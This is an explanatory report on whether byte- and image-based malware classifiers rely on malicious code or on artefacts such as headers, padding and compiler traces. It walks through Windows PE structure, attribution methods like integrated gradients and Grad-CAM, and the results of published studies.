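# Checking whether malware classifiers rely on malicious code or on artefacts

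## What does it mean for a malware classifier to rely on the right code?

A malware classifier is a program that scores how likely a file is to be malicious. Static classifiers examine the file without running it. Dynamic classifiers run the program in an isolated environment and analyse a record of what it did. Static classifiers are fast and perform very well by the usual measures. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, trained a neural network on only the first 50,000 bytes of each Windows program. It labelled 98.35% of 30,233 test files correctly and raised false alarms on 1.94% of the benign ones.

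A figure like that does not show what the network was using. It may have learned patterns in code that steals passwords or encrypts documents. It may also have learned that the malware in its training data came from a particular compiler or lacked a digital signature. A compiler trace like this is an artefact, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with malicious behaviour. A classifier that relies on artefacts scores well until it is tested on files where that correlation does not hold. Telling artefacts from malicious code requires some knowledge of what a Windows program contains, and where.

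### Inside a Windows program

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file opens with a DOS header, a leftover from the operating system that preceded Windows. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) explain in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* that only two things in it still matter, the letters MZ at the start and a number 60 bytes in that gives the position of the PE header. A tiny DOS program usually follows, to print a message that the file cannot run in DOS. Files built with Microsoft's compilers often have a "Rich header" nearby, which records the tools that produced them.

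The PE header itself comes next and records basic facts such as the processor type. The optional header, which every standalone program has despite its name, holds what Windows needs to load and start the program. A section table then lists the sections that make up the rest of the file and how Windows should load each one into memory.

The .text section normally holds the machine code. Other sections hold data (constants, pieces of text, the names of Windows functions that the program calls) and resources such as icons and version information. Each section has to begin at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, so the compiler fills the gaps with padding, known as slack bytes. Anything after the last section is the overlay. If a publisher has signed the program, the overlay contains the signature and certificate details such as the issuer's name.

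Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, treat the DOS header, the slack and the overlay as irrelevant to whether a program is malicious, and expect the code section to count most. That is a reasonable default, but where bytes sit in a file is only a rough guide to what they do. Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that malware developers can hide things in the unused space, and much of any program's .text is ordinary library code that also appears in harmless programs such as text editors. Many malicious files also have a renamed or missing .text section, so the team used the first section marked as executable instead.

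### Payloads and encryption routines

The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the harm. The CyberWire's glossary entry *payload* defines it similarly. Writers on packing often use the word for the whole hidden program that a wrapper carries, including its harmless parts. The narrower sense is useful here because the question is whether a classifier has found the harmful part.

Encryption is a harder case because malware uses it for two different purposes. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers this under *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019). Its examples include Conti, which uses a different AES-256 key for each file. The encryption routine is most or all of such a program's payload.

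Other malware uses encryption to conceal itself. The catalogue's entry *Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information* lists Agent Tesla, which decrypts its own text strings, and ANELLDR, which decrypts a payload with AES-256 and runs it in memory. These decryption routines do not damage anyone's documents, but they enable code that might.

An analyst who recognises AES in a file has learned little, because the same cipher appears in Conti, ANELLDR and plenty of legitimate software. The analyst can work out what the cipher is used for from the surrounding code, which determines what data goes into the routine and what happens to the result. Some ransomware has no cipher of its own. ShrinkLocker, another of MITRE ATT&CK's examples, uses BitLocker, the disk encryption tool that comes with Windows, so the relevant code is the code that calls BitLocker.

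### Packing

Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears only when it runs. According to *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025), execution begins in a small piece of code in the packed file called a stub, which reverses the compression or encryption, rebuilds the original program in memory, and passes control to it. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) notes that a malware author can pack a program several times with different packers, so that each layer hides another.

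A static classifier does not run the stub, so the payload's instructions stay packed and unreadable. *An Efficient Multi-Step Framework for Malware Packing Identification* (2022) warns that features taken from such a file describe what the packer inserted and not the original program. An explanation of the classifier's verdict therefore cannot point to the payload's instructions. At best it can point to the stub, or to the block of scrambled bytes that the stub would unpack.

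Part of a packed file stays readable. Windows still needs the headers to load the program, as *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) notes, so a classifier can still score packed files from what is left. The paper warns that models may learn the crude rule "packing = malicious", because most of the packed files in their training data are malware. This rule is unsafe because honest developers also pack programs, to shrink downloads or protect their work from copying.

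Eljamal and Hendawi's network shows something close to this. They grouped their test files by entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, which runs from 0 to 8 and is close to 8 for compressed or encrypted data. In the highest band, from 7 to 8, the network missed only 0.08% of the malware but wrongly flagged 14.24% of the benign files. Accuracy in that band was still 99.06%. Those rates imply that only about 300 of the band's 5,011 files were benign, so some 43 false alarms barely lowered its accuracy.

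Whether a classifier should use packing at all is debatable. The 2020 survey suggests that obfuscation may itself be a sign of malware. Even if it is, a classifier that relies on packing has not recognised a payload.

### Four ways of reading a program

What a classifier can rely on depends first on its input. Some networks take a file's raw bytes. MalConv, a much-studied example, turns each byte into a short list of learned numbers, slides filters along the sequence and keeps each filter's strongest response. Each position in its input is a position in the file, so it is fairly easy to locate the bytes that led to a verdict, but their location doesn't show what they do.

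Others convert the file into a greyscale image, filling it row by row with one pixel per byte, from black for 0 to white for 255. An image classifier then analyses its textures. The image adds relations between bytes that the program does not have. Vertically adjacent pixels may represent bytes that are hundreds of bytes apart in the file, and the values 0x74 and 0x75 become almost the same grey, although as Intel instructions they mean "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal". *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (2025), a survey of malware for connected devices, describes a system that instead makes five images per file, from the bytes, instructions, system calls, imported libraries and visible text.

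A third approach represents each file as a row in a table. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) uses 56,526 columns in nine families, including header fields, imported functions, text strings, and n-grams, which are short runs of bytes or instructions. The readable column names help, but a column may record only that a run of bytes occurs somewhere in the file, or only the highest entropy of any section. An analyst then has to go back to the file to find out what the column refers to.

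The remaining approach starts from the program's logic. A disassembler translates machine code back into instructions, and software groups these into functions or into a control-flow graph, whose nodes are stretches of code without branches and whose edges are the possible jumps between them. A classifier whose only input is this graph cannot rely on a certificate or a DOS header, but it can still rely on patterns that the compiler introduces. If the file is packed, the graph mostly represents the unpacking stub.

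### An invented example

The proportions are easier to follow with an invented example, a piece of ransomware that is exactly 1,000,000 bytes long and neither packed nor signed.

| Part of the file | Bytes | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Code, including an 8,000-byte encryption routine | 400,000 | 40% |
| Data and resources | 549,000 | 54.9% |
| Slack | 50,000 | 5% |

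The routine that encrypts the victim's files makes up 2% of the code and 0.8% of the whole file. Eljamal and Hendawi's network receives only the first 50,000 bytes of a file. If the code comes straight after the headers, those bytes contain the headers and an eighth of the code. If the routine begins at byte 200,000, the network cannot be relying on it, however accurate the network is. The version of MalConv that Demetrio and colleagues studied takes slightly more than a million bytes, so it would receive the entire file.

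### Relying on code, and three claims about it

In this report, a classifier "attends to" a part of a file if it relies on that part, meaning that the part made a difference to the output. Many networks also contain a component called attention, which assigns weights to parts of the input, but a high weight is at most a hint that the classifier relies on that part. The evidence for this comes from research on text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights were often uncorrelated with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights in trained models, observed how the predictions changed, and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to what matters.

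When an explanation highlights a stretch of code in a file the classifier has flagged, an analyst might conclude that the classifier "detects the ransomware's encryption". That conclusion combines three claims. The first is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what the classifier used. The second is that the highlighted code is malicious in function. The third is that the classifier's reliance on that code will hold up on files from other sources.

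Faithfulness is the hardest of these to judge by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They say the same of answers marked by experts, which record what a model should use and may differ from what it does use. For malware, agreement with an expert's labels is therefore evidence that an explanation points to code the classifier should use, but not that the classifier uses it. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position: The Explainability Paradox*, also distinguish agreement with human explanations from faithfulness to the model. Even agreement has had little testing, as the only expert evaluation of malware explanations they found involved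 one expert.

There is also no direct test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the current methods as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

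In practice, one of the three claims can be true while another is false. In one experiment, Mohammed and Zhang trained a classifier on unpacked benign files and packed malware, then fitted a small decision tree to imitate it. In four of five runs, the tree's most important feature was the text string QQSV. As machine code, those four bytes save registers at the start of an ordinary function. In the first run, the string occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in 339 of the 4,396 malicious ones, where packing had mostly scrambled it. If the tree imitates the classifier accurately, the explanation is faithful, but the feature it identifies is a trace of a compiler. The bytes are in .text, so the classifier would have passed a check that tested only whether it relied on the code section.

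An explanation can also convince analysts without reflecting what the classifier used. A tool that highlights anything resembling a known cipher would mark the 8,000-byte routine in the invented file, and every analyst would agree that the routine is malicious, even though the classifier's score came entirely from the 1,000 bytes of headers. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people have written. It learns to produce what people find convincing, but its output need not reflect the model it is supposed to explain.

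Even when an explanation is faithful and points to real malicious code, the classifier may rely on a pattern that does not last. It might have learned the exact bytes of that one routine. Another gang's ransomware that does the same harm with a different cipher (Akira, for instance, uses ChaCha) would lack those bytes. Packing the original file would also remove them.

A classifier that relies on something harmless, however, can keep working for a long time. When Mohammed and Zhang included packed programs among the benign files, in proportions from a fifth to all of them, fragments of signing certificates became the leading features and remained so at every proportion. Certificates are harmless, but the signed files in this collection were mostly benign, and a classifier could use certificates successfully on any other collection where that is true. It would do worse against Saint Bear,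 a group that copies code-signing certificates from other people's software, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020).

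## How is a verdict traced back to bytes, blocks and functions?

Analysts trace a verdict back to parts of a file by computing attributions, numbers that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the classifier's output. Some methods use the network's gradients, so the analyst needs a copy of the network. Others need only the classifier's outputs on altered files, so they also work on a commercial product that returns only a score. Attributions apply to the units the classifier takes in, such as bytes, pixels or blocks of code, and the analyst usually has to add them up over larger parts of the program before they are informative.

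### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score would change if that input changed slightly. It seems a natural measure of importance, but it fails once the score has levelled off. If a network is already certain that a file is malicious, a slight change to the code that made it certain may not move the score at all, and that code gets a gradient close to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline, a reference input meant to carry no signal, moves towards the real input in small steps, and averages the gradients along the way. For a network $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $b$, the attribution $A_i$ of feature $i$ is

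$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to feature $i$. As $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, all features move together in a straight line. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front of it is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input.

Suppose a score equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is 0, although the score has risen from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the distance from baseline to input and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the score.

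The attributions of all the features add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, derive it from the chain rule. Over each tiny step along the path, the score changes by the sum of every feature's gradient times that feature's movement, and these changes add up to the total change in the score. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the attributions' total within 5% of $F(x) - F(b)$, and they advise developers to check this each time. Perasso and colleagues used 50 steps for their malware classifiers.

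Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the features. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two feature values, which are both 0 at the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the file. Integrated gradients credits the entire rise to the feature that reaches 1, because the other is larger all along the straight line from the baseline to the file and never limits the score. The idea behind SHAP is to average each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be switched on, which would credit each with half. If a classifier reacts only when a file contains both code that lists documents and code that encrypts them, integrated gradients could therefore highlight just one of the two.

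### Bytes have no halfway point

The method suits photographs because a pixel can brighten gradually from black to its real value. A byte can't change gradually, since there is no instruction halfway between "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal". Researchers can instead compute gradients on the byte's embedding, the learned numbers that MalConv substitutes for it. Demetrio and colleagues did this with eight numbers per byte, producing a table of about a million rows and eight columns. They averaged each row to get one score per byte, positive if the byte pushed the verdict towards malicious and negative if it pushed towards benign. Averaging rather than adding makes the scores sum to an eighth of the change in output, but it does not affect which bytes rank highest.

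The straight path still passes through inputs that no file could produce. Halfway along, every position holds a vector midway between the embeddings of the baseline and the real byte, and the network was never trained on such vectors. Researchers who explain language models have the same problem. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that points on the line may be far from any real word, and *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) bends the path to keep it close to real words. MalConv has only 257 input values, compared with a language model's thousands of words, so a bent path might still have to cross wide gaps.

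Choosing the baseline takes as much care as choosing the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores close to zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. For MalConv, Demetrio and colleagues considered a file filled with zero bytes and an empty file. MalConv pads short files with the value 256, which is not a real byte, so an empty file becomes a row of 256s. Demetrio and colleagues chose the empty file because it produced no response, whereas the zero-filled file scored 20% malicious.

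The choice of baseline affects the explanation in two ways. If a file scores 95%, completeness means that the attributions account for 75 percentage points with the zero-filled baseline, and the other 20 are not attributed to any byte. Any byte that equals its baseline value also gets an attribution of exactly zero, because $x_i - b_i$ is zero. With the zero-filled baseline, this includes slack that the compiler filled with zeros, however heavily the network relied on it.

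An empty baseline helps explain why the network flagged this file rather than an empty one, but an analyst usually wants to know why it flagged this file rather than an ordinary program. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant that averages over many baselines drawn from the training data, and an analyst could restrict those to benign files. But byte 200,000 of one program has no particular relation to byte 200,000 of another, so a position-by-position comparison would be hard to interpret.

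### Heatmaps on byte images

For classifiers that convert files into images, the usual tool is Grad-CAM. An image network passes its input through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where in the image its pattern occurred. Grad-CAM uses the last and smallest set of maps. In the notation of Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, $A^k$ is the $k$-th map, $y$ is the score of the class to be explained, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a map. The heatmap $L$ is

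$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. Software then stretches the result to the size of the image and overlays it. Their network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and its final maps are 7 by 7, so the smooth heatmap an analyst sees is interpolated from 49 numbers.

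The final map is too coarse to find a single routine. Suppose the 1,000,000 bytes of the invented ransomware become an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which is then shrunk to 224 by 224. Each cell of the final map covers a square of about 143 by 143 original pixels, or roughly 20,400 bytes. These bytes lie in 143 separate runs, one from each row of the square, with 857 bytes between one run and the next, so they are spread over about 143,000 bytes of the file.

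If the 8,000-byte encryption routine begins at byte 200,000, it fills eight full rows of the original image, which shrink to less than two rows of pixels. The routine crosses all seven cells in one row of the grid but makes up less than 6% of each, so even a bright cell covers mostly other content. The real resolution is even lower, because in a deep network each cell also responds to pixels outside its own square.

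Bhavikatti and Stamp avoided shrinking by using only the first 50,176 bytes of each file, one per pixel. In their plain greyscale images, each heatmap cell covers 1,024 bytes scattered over about 7,000. This is much finer than in a shrunken image, but the rest of the file is left out. They also tested other layouts, including one that follows a Hilbert curve, a winding line that keeps neighbouring bytes closer together. Another plots how often each pair of byte values occurs, so a bright spot in its heatmap identifies certain pairs but doesn't show where they are in the file.

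HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient instead of by the map's average gradient. Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *Through the Static*, prefer it because averaging can blur the heatmap. Bhavikatti and Stamp compared the two methods and found an average difference of 0.00000004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they attributed to the small size of the final feature maps. Their network's design is enough to explain the result, because the network averages each feature map over all its cells before the final layers. Every cell in a map therefore has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. The two methods can differ in networks without that averaging step, or at earlier layers.

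A heatmap also depends on the class it is computed for. Bhavikatti and Stamp sorted malware into 17 families and always computed the heatmap for the true family. Their greyscale network classified only 59.2% of test files correctly. For the rest, the heatmap shows the evidence for a family that the network did not predict.

The bright regions are harder to interpret in malware images than in photographs, where they often coincide with a recognisable object. Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026) warn in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* that these regions may reflect byte layout, padding or artefacts of the conversion into an image.

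Activation maps can also work without an image. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), which introduced MalConv, applied a similar technique to raw bytes. MalConv keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so the map is blank except where those responses occurred. The researchers could then identify which section of the file each response came from.

### LIME and LEMNA

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of one input, blanks out a random selection of features in each, and records the classifier's score for every copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which features remain, and uses the formula's coefficients as the attributions. The formula is a surrogate model, a simple imitation of the classifier, and is meant to be accurate only for inputs close to the original.

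But classifiers are often not linear even there. For example, a classifier might score a file 0.9 if it contains either or both of two encryption routines and 0.1 if it contains neither. Over the four possible combinations, the best linear fit gives each routine a coefficient of 0.4 and predicts a score of 1.1 for the file with both. An analyst using this fit would expect removing one routine from that file to lower the score by 0.4, but the score would stay at 0.9.

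Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed *LEMNA* for security software, where they expected both this problem and strong dependence between neighbouring features. LEMNA fits a mixture of several linear formulas and uses the one that best matches the classifier around the input. It also limits how much the coefficients of adjacent features can differ:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_j - \beta_{j-1}| \le S$$

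where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $M$ is the number of features. A small $S$ makes neighbouring bytes share credit, which suits machine code because one instruction can span several bytes. Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001 for machine code and to 10,000 for features of PDF files, which are relatively independent. In both cases they used 500 altered copies and six formulas, and an explanation took about ten seconds.

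Their tests used small inputs. One network located the starts of functions in sequences of up to 200 bytes, and the other classified PDF files from 135 features. For a whole Windows program, 500 altered copies are too few to determine a million separate coefficients. In *FINER*, He, Lou and colleagues (2023) applied LIME to an Android malware classifier that takes in a program's instructions, 28,245 of them in their example. The instructions LIME highlighted were scattered across the program and gave hardly any idea of what it did.

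He and colleagues instead blank out whole functions, so the surrogate has one coefficient per function. This simplifies the calculation and gives analysts a unit they can read. They fill each gap with material from benign software. The filler affects the result, because the altered file may be unlike any real program and the classifier's score for it may mean little. Deletion tests, which remove the highlighted code to see whether the verdict changes, have the same problem.

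### Attention weights

Some classifiers contain an attention layer, whose weights can look like an explanation of the verdict, but a high weight doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution. The layer takes a vector for each part of the input, assigns the vectors weights that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum. Each part's contribution therefore depends on its vector as well as its weight. Suppose the final layer simply adds up contributions, and one function has a weight of 0.9 but a vector that would add only 0.1 points to the score at a weight of 1. It contributes 0.09 points. Another function with a weight of 0.1 and a vector worth 5 points contributes 0.5, more than five times as much.

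Attention weights can also mislead because earlier layers often mix information between neighbouring parts, so a vector labelled as one function may carry information about the code around it. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory, an input can also affect the output through that memory, and the attention weights don't include this effect. Since the weights are never negative, they also cannot distinguish code that raised the score from code that lowered it. These effects could help explain the weak link between weights and importance that Jain and Wallace found in text classifiers.

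### Picking out part of a graph

When a classifier's input is a control-flow graph, an explanation can be a part of that graph. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) describes graph explainers as methods that identify the nodes, edges or substructures that influence a prediction. A graph neural network starts with a vector describing the instructions in each block of code. It repeatedly combines each block's vector with those of connected blocks, then computes a verdict from all the vectors.

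GNNExplainer, a widely used tool, gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 and scales the information that flows along the edge by that number. It then adjusts the numbers, trying both to keep the original verdict and to make the numbers as small as possible. The edges that still have high values form the explanation. An analyst can open the connected blocks in a disassembler and read them, which makes them much more useful than a list of scattered bytes.

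Even if the selected subgraph is sufficient for the verdict, it may not be necessary. When a program has two encryption routines that would each trigger the verdict, the pressure towards small explanations tends to leave only one in the subgraph. An analyst would be wrong to conclude that the network had ignored the other.

### Surrogate trees for the whole classifier

All these methods explain one verdict at a time, but a global surrogate imitates the classifier across a whole collection of files. The analyst runs the classifier on the collection and trains a small decision tree to predict its verdicts instead of the true labels. The tests at the top of the tree, such as whether a file contains a certain text string, suggest what the classifier uses in general. Mohammed and Zhang found the string QQSV with such a tree.

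TRUSTEE, a tool from network security, refines the procedure. It finds examples where the tree and the classifier disagree, adds them to the tree's training data, labelled with the classifier's verdicts, and retrains the tree. It repeats this process several times, selects a tree that agrees well with those from the other runs, and prunes it to a few branches that a person can read.

Analysts judge such a tree by how often its verdicts match the classifier's, but the two can reach the same verdicts for different reasons. If nearly all the malware in a collection is both packed and unsigned, a tree that checks for a signature can closely match a classifier that relies on packing. Their verdicts would differ only on files that are packed and signed, or unpacked and unsigned.

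A tree also needs features that people can understand, so it is of little use on raw bytes. Even with such features, its explanation cannot include information that was lost when software extracted them, a limit that He and colleagues describe for attribution methods in general.

### From byte scores to sections and functions

A million byte scores are too many to read, so analysts combine them by section or function. The section table gives the position and length of each section in the file, and a disassembler gives the same for each function. There are several ways to combine the scores, and they can give the highest score to different sections or functions. The following scores are invented.

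| Part of the file | Byte scores | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption routine | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Library code | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Header | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The encryption routine ranks first by signed sum, the library code by absolute sum, and the header by sum of squares. Signed sums preserve completeness, so they show how much each part moved the score overall, but strong opposing effects within a part cancel out. Absolute sums count every effect regardless of direction, so the library code ranks first even though its net effect on the score is zero. Squaring gives extra weight to single high values.

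Published studies combine scores in different ways. Demetrio and colleagues use signed sums, while He and colleagues use absolute sums when they convert gradient scores into function scores. Perasso and colleagues sum the squared scores for each part and divide by the total for the file. Squaring removes the sign, so a code section with a share of one half did not necessarily supply half of the malicious score, and may even have pushed the verdict towards benign. Percentages from studies that combine scores differently are therefore not comparable.

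All three sums favour large regions. If the scores were scattered at random, a section with 40% of the bytes would get about 40% of the total. Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that larger sections contribute more to their results. One remedy is to divide each region's summed attribution by its area, as XRAI, a method for photographs, does according to Sarpong and Commey. The equivalent for a program is to divide a region's share of the attribution by its share of the bytes, which gives its density relative to the file's average. For the invented ransomware, made-up absolute sums might give the following result.

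| Part of the file | Share of bytes | Share of attribution | Relative density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| Encryption routine | 0.8% | 8% | 10 |
| Other code | 39.2% | 42% | 1.1 |
| Data and resources | 54.9% | 43% | 0.8 |
| Slack | 5% | 2% | 0.4 |

The routine received ten times the average attribution per byte, and the headers received even more. The routine still looks minor by total attribution, which suggests that the classifier relies mainly on data and ordinary code. An analyst who reported only that half of the attribution fell in the code section would miss how concentrated it was in the routine and the headers.

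Density, by contrast, exaggerates the importance of small regions. In a file of one million bytes, a two-byte header field with only 0.1% of the total attribution would have 500 times the average density. Reporting both total attribution and density for each region lets a reader distinguish a small region with a large effect from one that merely contains a single high score.

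## What do classifiers that read raw bytes or images rely on?

Researchers have found that these classifiers rely on header fields, compiler traces, constants, padding and code. The proportions depend on the network, the files and how the researchers add up the attribution scores. In the most detailed measurement of byte-based networks, about half of the attribution fell in the code section. A few teams have traced highlighted regions back to the file by hand, but none compared those regions with code that an expert had marked as a payload.

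### Headers in MalConv

In 2019, Demetrio and colleagues used integrated gradients to score how each byte of a malicious file affected the verdict of a MalConv model trained on EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs. When they added up the signed scores for each part of a program, the PE header and the optional header outweighed the other parts, though the code section also had a large effect. Some bytes of the DOS header also raised or lowered the model's output, although Windows ignores almost all of that header.

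In their abstract, the researchers go further and conclude that MalConv learns nothing meaningful from the code and data sections. Their chart supports this less than it might seem to, because code has a large share in it and a section's total can't show whether the network found something meaningful there. The chart also appears to describe a single program, so it is hard to know how typical it is.

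In a further experiment, changing only the DOS header flipped the verdict on 52 of 60 malicious files. A classifier that relied firmly on malicious code should have kept its verdict, because that code was still there. However, the result does not prove that the original header bytes had produced the malicious verdict, because unusual values can strongly affect a network's output even in a place that normally has little influence.

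Bose, Barao and Liu returned to MalConv a year later in *Explaining AI for Malware Detection* (2020). According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022), they proposed a framework for explaining, layer by layer, how a deep network generalises to real-world test files. Perasso and colleagues cite this work and the 2019 study to support the view that malware networks learn useless features, which could make the networks less robust.

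### Features that analysts recognise

Results for a deeper network were more encouraging. Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, studied a network that passes the first 102,400 bytes of a file through five layers of filters, where MalConv has one. They trained one version at the security company FireEye on 7.27 million files, half of them malicious, and two more on 15.62 million files, a fifth of them malicious. One of those two used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation.

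The version with the smallest training set did best on 16.55 million newer files. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.943. The larger training set gave 0.919, and adding dropout lowered this to 0.869.

Coull and Gardner then examined the 96 filters in the first layer, each of which covers 11 bytes at a time. They disassembled six components of the WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit ransomware and looked up where the most active filters responded. Some filters responded to common instruction patterns, such as a series of push instructions, which often prepare a function call. Others responded to text. In one program, a filter responded to the names CryptGenKey, CryptDecrypt and CryptEncrypt, which belong to Windows functions that ransomware can use to encrypt files.

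The first-layer filter that responded to encryption-related function names was reacting to particular letters, including "C" and "r". Its loose pattern also matched many other function names, so the response does not show that the network had learned to recognise encryption. A strong response in the first layer may also have little effect on the verdict, since four more layers of filters follow.

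The researchers measured the effect on the final score with GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here drawn from 4,000 real files, half of them malicious. In the WannaCry worm, the influential features included a checksum field set to zero, a missing certificate and a .data section that takes up over ten times more space in memory than in the file. The import table of a second program embedded in the worm was also influential, as were the names of imported functions that open web addresses and create Windows services. The instruction patterns from the first layer were no longer among the important features.

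The presence of a Rich header pushed the score towards benign. Microsoft's linker adds this header, while a fair amount of malware is built with other tools such as Delphi, so the network had in effect learned to recognise the toolchain. Because the header's contents look almost random, Coull and Gardner think the network detected it from the position of a text string that directly follows it.

They consider these results a success because experts who design malware features by hand choose many of the same ones. That is good evidence that the features help to separate malware from other files. It is much weaker evidence that the network detects malicious behaviour, because a zero checksum is harmless, a Rich header shows only how someone built the program, and expert feature lists also contain artefacts.

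The imported function names are more closely tied to what a program does, because a program normally has to import a Windows function or look it up to use it. But Coull and Gardner acknowledge that the network cannot connect a name in the import table to the code that calls the function. The network could therefore treat a program that lists CreateServiceA but never calls it much like one that installs a malicious service.

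They also contrast their findings with those for MalConv, and suggest that depth and plentiful training data let a network learn richer features from the whole input. That may be right, but the two studies used different training data, test files and attribution methods as well as different networks. Many of the deeper network's strongest features were also in the headers. The published end-to-end chart covers only the WannaCry worm, so it doesn't show how often the network relies on imports rather than, say, checksums.

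### How much of the attribution falls in the code section

Perasso and colleagues compared the two designs more directly in 2025. They applied integrated gradients to MalConv and to a network with Coull and Gardner's design, which they call BBDNN. Both networks were trained on EMBER and given the same test files. The 210 malicious files consisted of 30 each of backdoors, coin miners, droppers, keyloggers, ransomware, remote access trojans and other trojans. The 210 benign files came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation.

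The table gives the average share of the squared attribution that fell in each of four regions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. "Rest of file" is the share outside the four regions, and "margin" is the code's share minus the shares of the DOS header, slack and overlay.

| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack | Code | Overlay | Rest of file | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
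| MalConv | Benign | 0.0493 | 0.2567 | 0.5388 | 0 | 0.1552 | 0.2328 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 0.0705 | 0.0911 | 0.5111 | 0 | 0.3273 | 0.3495 |
| BBDNN | Benign | 0.0228 | 0.4082 | 0.4802 | 0 | 0.0888 | 0.0492 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 0.0273 | 0.1117 | 0.5529 | 0 | 0.3081 | 0.4139 |

Code has the largest share in every row of the table. Perasso and colleagues use the average margin as an overall score, which is positive when code outweighs the three regions they consider irrelevant. They report 0.294 for MalConv and 0.250 for BBDNN. The margins in the table average about 0.291 and 0.232. The difference for BBDNN is too large to be a rounding error, but both averages are still positive and MalConv's is still higher.

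MalConv leads only because of the benign files. On malware, BBDNN has the larger margin, 0.41 against 0.35. On benign files, BBDNN's margin is only about 0.05, because slack receives 41% of the attribution and code 48%. An analyst who cares mainly about why the network flags malware would rank BBDNN above MalConv.

The benign files are the weakest part of the design. All 210 came from one Windows installation, so they have much the same origin and perhaps similar build settings, which affect how much slack a file contains and where. The networks were not trained on these files, but the averages may describe their response to Windows system files rather than to benign software in general. Games, installers and accounting programs might give quite different shares. The difference in slack between benign and malicious files could also be partly a difference between Microsoft's build tools and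 everyone else's.

The zeros for the overlay also don't show how either network would treat an overlay in a file short enough to be read in full. This version of MalConv takes only the first megabyte of a file, and BBDNN only the first 100 kilobytes. The overlay comes at the very end, and Perasso and colleagues note that most of their files are longer than a megabyte, so neither network received the overlay from those files.

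Cutting off the input also changes how much of it is code. The invented ransomware from earlier has 1,000 bytes of headers followed by 400,000 bytes of code, so its first 102,400 bytes would contain 101,400 bytes of code, or 99% of the input. If that code received 0.55 of the attribution, BBDNN's average share for malware, it would have little more than half the average attribution per byte. Real files vary, but when the input is mostly code, most of the attribution can fall on code even if code bytes get no more attribution each than other bytes.

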